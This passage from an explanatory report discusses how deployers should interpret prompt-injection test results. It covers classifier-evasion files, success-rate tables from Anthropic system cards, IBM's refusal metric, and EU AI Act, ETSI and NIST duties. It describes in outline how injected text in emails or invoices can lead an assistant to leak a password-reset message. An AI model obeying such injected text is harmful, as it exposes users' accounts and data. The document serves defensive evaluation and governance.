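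Rate limits help only a little here. A limit on outgoing mail does little because one message is enough for a leak. If the assistant handled only five emails a day from each unknown address, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of success per address per day. The attacker could get around this limit by using more addresses.

Failures of the file classifier are the hardest to notice. The recipient doesn't know which scanner examined a file, and nobody could check the types of 10,000 files a day by hand. Such a classifier normally gives the same answer for the same bytes, so an attacker who finds one file that it misclassifies can send that file to every customer. The actual number of successful attacks could therefore be far above 100 a day.

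The scanner should therefore use the classifier's answer only to add scans. If the file extension or an older rule-based check points to the PDF scanner, the file goes there whatever the classifier's answer. When the checks disagree, every scanner examines the file. Suppose a service handles a million files a day, the checks disagree on 3% of them, and a full scan takes two seconds. The additional scans would take about 17 hours of computing time a day, which is little for a service of that size.

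Running every scanner on a random 1% of files would catch about one of the 100 misrouted files a day. That is too few to protect anyone, but it would show the operator that an attack is under way. Query limits help only if the attacker has to practise on the deployed classifier, which was not the case with Magika.

### A different model, a different application or another test

Replacing the model immediately is the right response to a bad result when the output itself is the harm and nothing outside the model could catch it. It is also right when another model resists the same adaptive attacker much better in the deployer's own setting.

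Changing the application often achieves more than changing the model. Anthropic published attack success rates for its Chrome extension with several models, under both an older and an improved set of safeguards.

| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
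| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

With the old safeguards, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 would have lowered the rate from 10.8% to 7.6%. Keeping Sonnet 4.5 and improving the safeguards lowered it to 1.9%. The old safeguards made almost no difference to Opus 4.5, so a claim that a product "has safeguards" means little without a measurement of their effect. Anthropic ran these tests itself, using its own attacker. The 1.4% is close to the rate in the three deployments above.

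The application needs to change if a successful attack could cause damage that depends on access the task doesn't require, or damage that nobody could undo. An assistant that can delete a company's files should lose that permission even if its model has the highest robustness score on the market.

If an existing safeguard may stop the attack, the deployer should run an end-to-end test first. In the email example, the filter deleted every wording that beat the bare model, so before buying a more expensive model, the company should find out whether an attacker who knows about the filter can get past it. A product with tools also needs an end-to-end test before release, even if the model's intrinsic result is very good.

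### When to test again

A recommendation is valid only for the configuration behind it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from a European standards organisation, tells developers to treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. It also requires a new look at the threats whenever someone adds or changes a configuration option. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing at least before deployment and then regularly, with an updated set of attacks. Together with the examples above, this suggests testing again after:

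- a new model version, including one that the developer installs behind the same interface
- a change in the model's settings, the system prompt or a filter
- a new tool, permission or source of data
- a newly published attack that would fit the product
- an incident, or a sudden rise in blocked attempts
- a change in what is at stake, for example when the legal department starts using a tool built for marketing
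- any fix for an earlier finding

Even a single setting can have a large and unpredictable effect on robustness. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8, turning off extended thinking raised the share of successful attacks from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. The two tests used different attacks, so it is unclear why the effects went in opposite directions, but a deployer who turned off extended thinking to save time could not have predicted whether attacks would succeed more or less often.

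After a change, the tester needs to repeat only the tests it affects. If the summariser gets a "send" button, the model's intrinsic result still holds, but the tester has to trace the consequences of a failure again and repeat the end-to-end test. If the model is replaced, the tester has to repeat the intrinsic test as well. The OWASP AI Exchange advises keeping attacks that the owner dismissed as harmless, because they need another look when the use changes.

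Deployers can retest an updated model only if they know it has changed. ETSI recommends that developers offer preview access and versioned interfaces, so that a deployer can stay on the old model while testing the new one.

### IBM's metric and Anthropic's system card

Published documents rarely go through all five steps. IBM, for example, offers a list of remedies and a score from 0 to 1. Its *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric* (2025) describes the score, which is part of watsonx.governance, IBM's software for overseeing AI. The software sends jailbreaks and prompt injections at three levels of difficulty to a prompt template, meaning a model together with the deployer's instructions. It then searches the answers for phrases that indicate a refusal and counts any answer without one against the template.

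IBM calls the score a lower bound on real robustness, because a model may deflect an attack without using one of the listed phrases. The score is a lower bound only if every answer that contains a listed phrase is harmless. A model that apologises and then supplies the forbidden instructions would pass. A stronger attack could also lower the score, as in any test that uses attacks.

Refusal is an especially poor measure of resistance to prompt injection. An email assistant that ignores a sentence hidden in an invoice and correctly summarises the invoice has done its job, but the refusal metric would apparently count this as a failure because the answer contains no refusal.

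IBM's suggested remedies include choosing a model with safety training, tightening the instructions, filtering inputs and outputs, and restricting languages and input length. IBM gives the same list for every score and use, although it adds that the right actions depend on the use case. The list doesn't include tool permissions, confirmation steps or monitoring, so the deployer of the email assistant would get no advice about the send function.

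Anthropic's July 2026 system card covers the early steps much better. In the threat model it states for its adaptive tests, the attacker optimises attacks against the test scenarios themselves and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk being detected when they try repeatedly. That reasoning fits an attack on one company's private assistant, but it is less convincing for a product anyone can subscribe to, since an attacker can practise on their own account.

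The card separates settings, and it reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The results for Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking are:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | No safeguards: attempts | No safeguards: scenarios | With safeguards: attempts | With safeguards: scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
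| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, 0.56% of attack attempts succeeded, but they broke 13 scenarios, a third of the total. The share of scenarios broken is more relevant to a deployer whose product resembles one of those 13.

The safeguards also differ between rows. For coding and screen use, they are probes that check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. For the browser, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and it calls the probes and classifier together "auto mode". Claude Cowork, the product used for the browser test, always runs the probes, but auto mode is optional. The card gives no browser result for customers who leave auto mode off, though it would fall somewhere between 3.70% and 0%.

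Safeguards help much more in some settings than in others. When Claude Opus 5 operated a screen without extended thinking, attacks succeeded 0.39% of the time without probes and 0.43% with them, a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts at a graphical interface only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

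A product may also contain more than one model. Some of Anthropic's classifiers switch a conversation from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. If a switch happened during a browser task, the relevant rate without safeguards would be Claude Opus 4.8's 31.5%.

The card's section on prompt injection does not trace consequences or recommend controls for particular uses. Anthropic could hardly do this for applications it has never seen, but it could publish worked examples like the three above. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, Anthropic does give developers who build on its API the general advice to add safeguards comparable to those in its own chat application.

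### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than this text does. It defines a provider as anyone who develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system in their work. A company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model is usually the system's provider, and it is also a deployer if its own staff use the assistant.

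Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act set duties for high-risk systems, such as certain systems used in hiring or education, and Articles 53 and 55 set duties for general-purpose models. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

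| Article | Attaches to | Main duty relevant to testing | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | High-risk system | The provider gives deployers instructions that state the tested level of robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products |
| 15 | High-risk system | The provider achieves an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Same dates as Article 13 |
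| 53 | General-purpose model | The provider documents the model for authorities and for companies that build on it | 2 August 2025 |
| 55 | General-purpose model with systemic risk | The provider conducts and documents adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks | 2 August 2025 |

The European Commission's *Article 13* comes closest to the method above. The instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected robustness. They must cover human oversight and maintenance, including software updates, and where relevant explain how to collect and interpret logs. A provider who does this properly will have stated most of the threat model and some of its gaps.

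But most summarisers and email assistants are probably not high-risk systems, so their builders will depend on the documentation they receive as companies integrating the model under the European Commission's *Article 53*. *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of that documentation, beginning with a general description of the model. Unlike Article 13, Article 53 does not require the documentation to state a tested level of robustness.

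Article 55, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires adversarial testing of the model to find systemic risks. One stolen password-reset message would hardly count as a systemic risk. The article also does not require the developer to share the results with everyone who builds on the model.

A company that builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model could have to state the system's robustness under Article 13 of the EU AI Act without having received a figure for the model. Even if it had that figure, it could not simply copy it, because its duty concerns the system, so it will need to run its own end-to-end test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the rules for both systems and models.

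A developer that sells its model only inside finished applications still has the duties that apply to models, because the European Commission says that building a model into one's own marketed system counts as placing the model on the market. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk.

### ETSI, British and American guidance

For products outside the high-risk rules, ETSI's standard is more useful to deployers. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw conflicting standards. It builds on a voluntary British government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports.

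ETSI covers both models and systems and divides the work between developers and "system operators", who put a model or system to use. The word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and the difference matters for test results:

- Developers *shall* tell operators about security threats they cannot resolve, but only *should* share the findings of their tests.
- Developers *shall* test what they release, and operators *shall* test the system before deployment, with the developers' support.
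- Anyone who plans to use a released model *shall* run its evaluations again.
- Both *shall* give the system only the permissions it needs.
- Operators *shall* keep logs, but only *should* analyse them.

A developer could thus meet the standard by warning customers that prompt injection remains possible, without telling them how often it succeeds. An operator could meet the logging requirement with logs that nobody reads. In both cases, a tester should recommend the optional part as well. The standard doesn't set an acceptable attack success rate, and it leaves operators to choose controls based on cost and the company's tolerance for risk.

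In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks in context. The most practical American advice on test results comes from CAISI, a part of NIST. CAISI reported a separate success rate for each injected task in its hijacking tests, so a deployer can match those rates to the tools their own agent has.

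### Whether such advice shifts responsibility to deployers

Nearly every recommendation above gives the deployer more work, although the weakness is in the developer's model. The developer could reduce that weakness once for all customers, and has the parameters, computing power and specialists that a small company lacks. The developer can also use its documentation as an excuse after a leak, by pointing to the warning that customers should add a confirmation step.

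ETSI requires operators to tell end users about unresolved threats, which can shift the burden to those users. VentureBeat reports that Willison objects to telling ordinary users to watch for signs of prompt injection, and the email example supports him. The employee can't see the hidden sentence, and can't recognise the attack until the assistant asks to send something strange. Deployers therefore can't count a warning to be careful as a control. A confirmation screen that displays the recipient and the full message gives employees something they can check, although some will click through without checking.

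The objection is much weaker for permissions. Only the company knows whether its assistant needs to read password-reset messages, so the developer can't settle that question through training. A developer also can't honestly promise that a model will never fail. If deployers are told about a 1% failure rate, they can design for it. Without that information, they will probably give the model too much access.

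It makes sense to assign each control to whoever knows enough to apply it and can do so most easily. The developer is responsible for training the model, providing general-purpose filters, reporting test results for each setting and giving notice of changes. The company that runs the application is responsible for permissions, confirmation steps, monitoring and the decision to deploy.

By this standard, the objection is right about general-purpose safeguards. Anthropic presents auto mode as a feature of its own products. A company that builds a browser agent directly on Claude Opus 5 may have to start from the 3.70% and rebuild protections that Anthropic has already built and tested. Advice to "add comparable safeguards" leaves each customer to repeat that work, and a small company will probably do it worse. Model developers could avoid this by shipping the model with the same safeguards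 on by default and publishing the results for that configuration.
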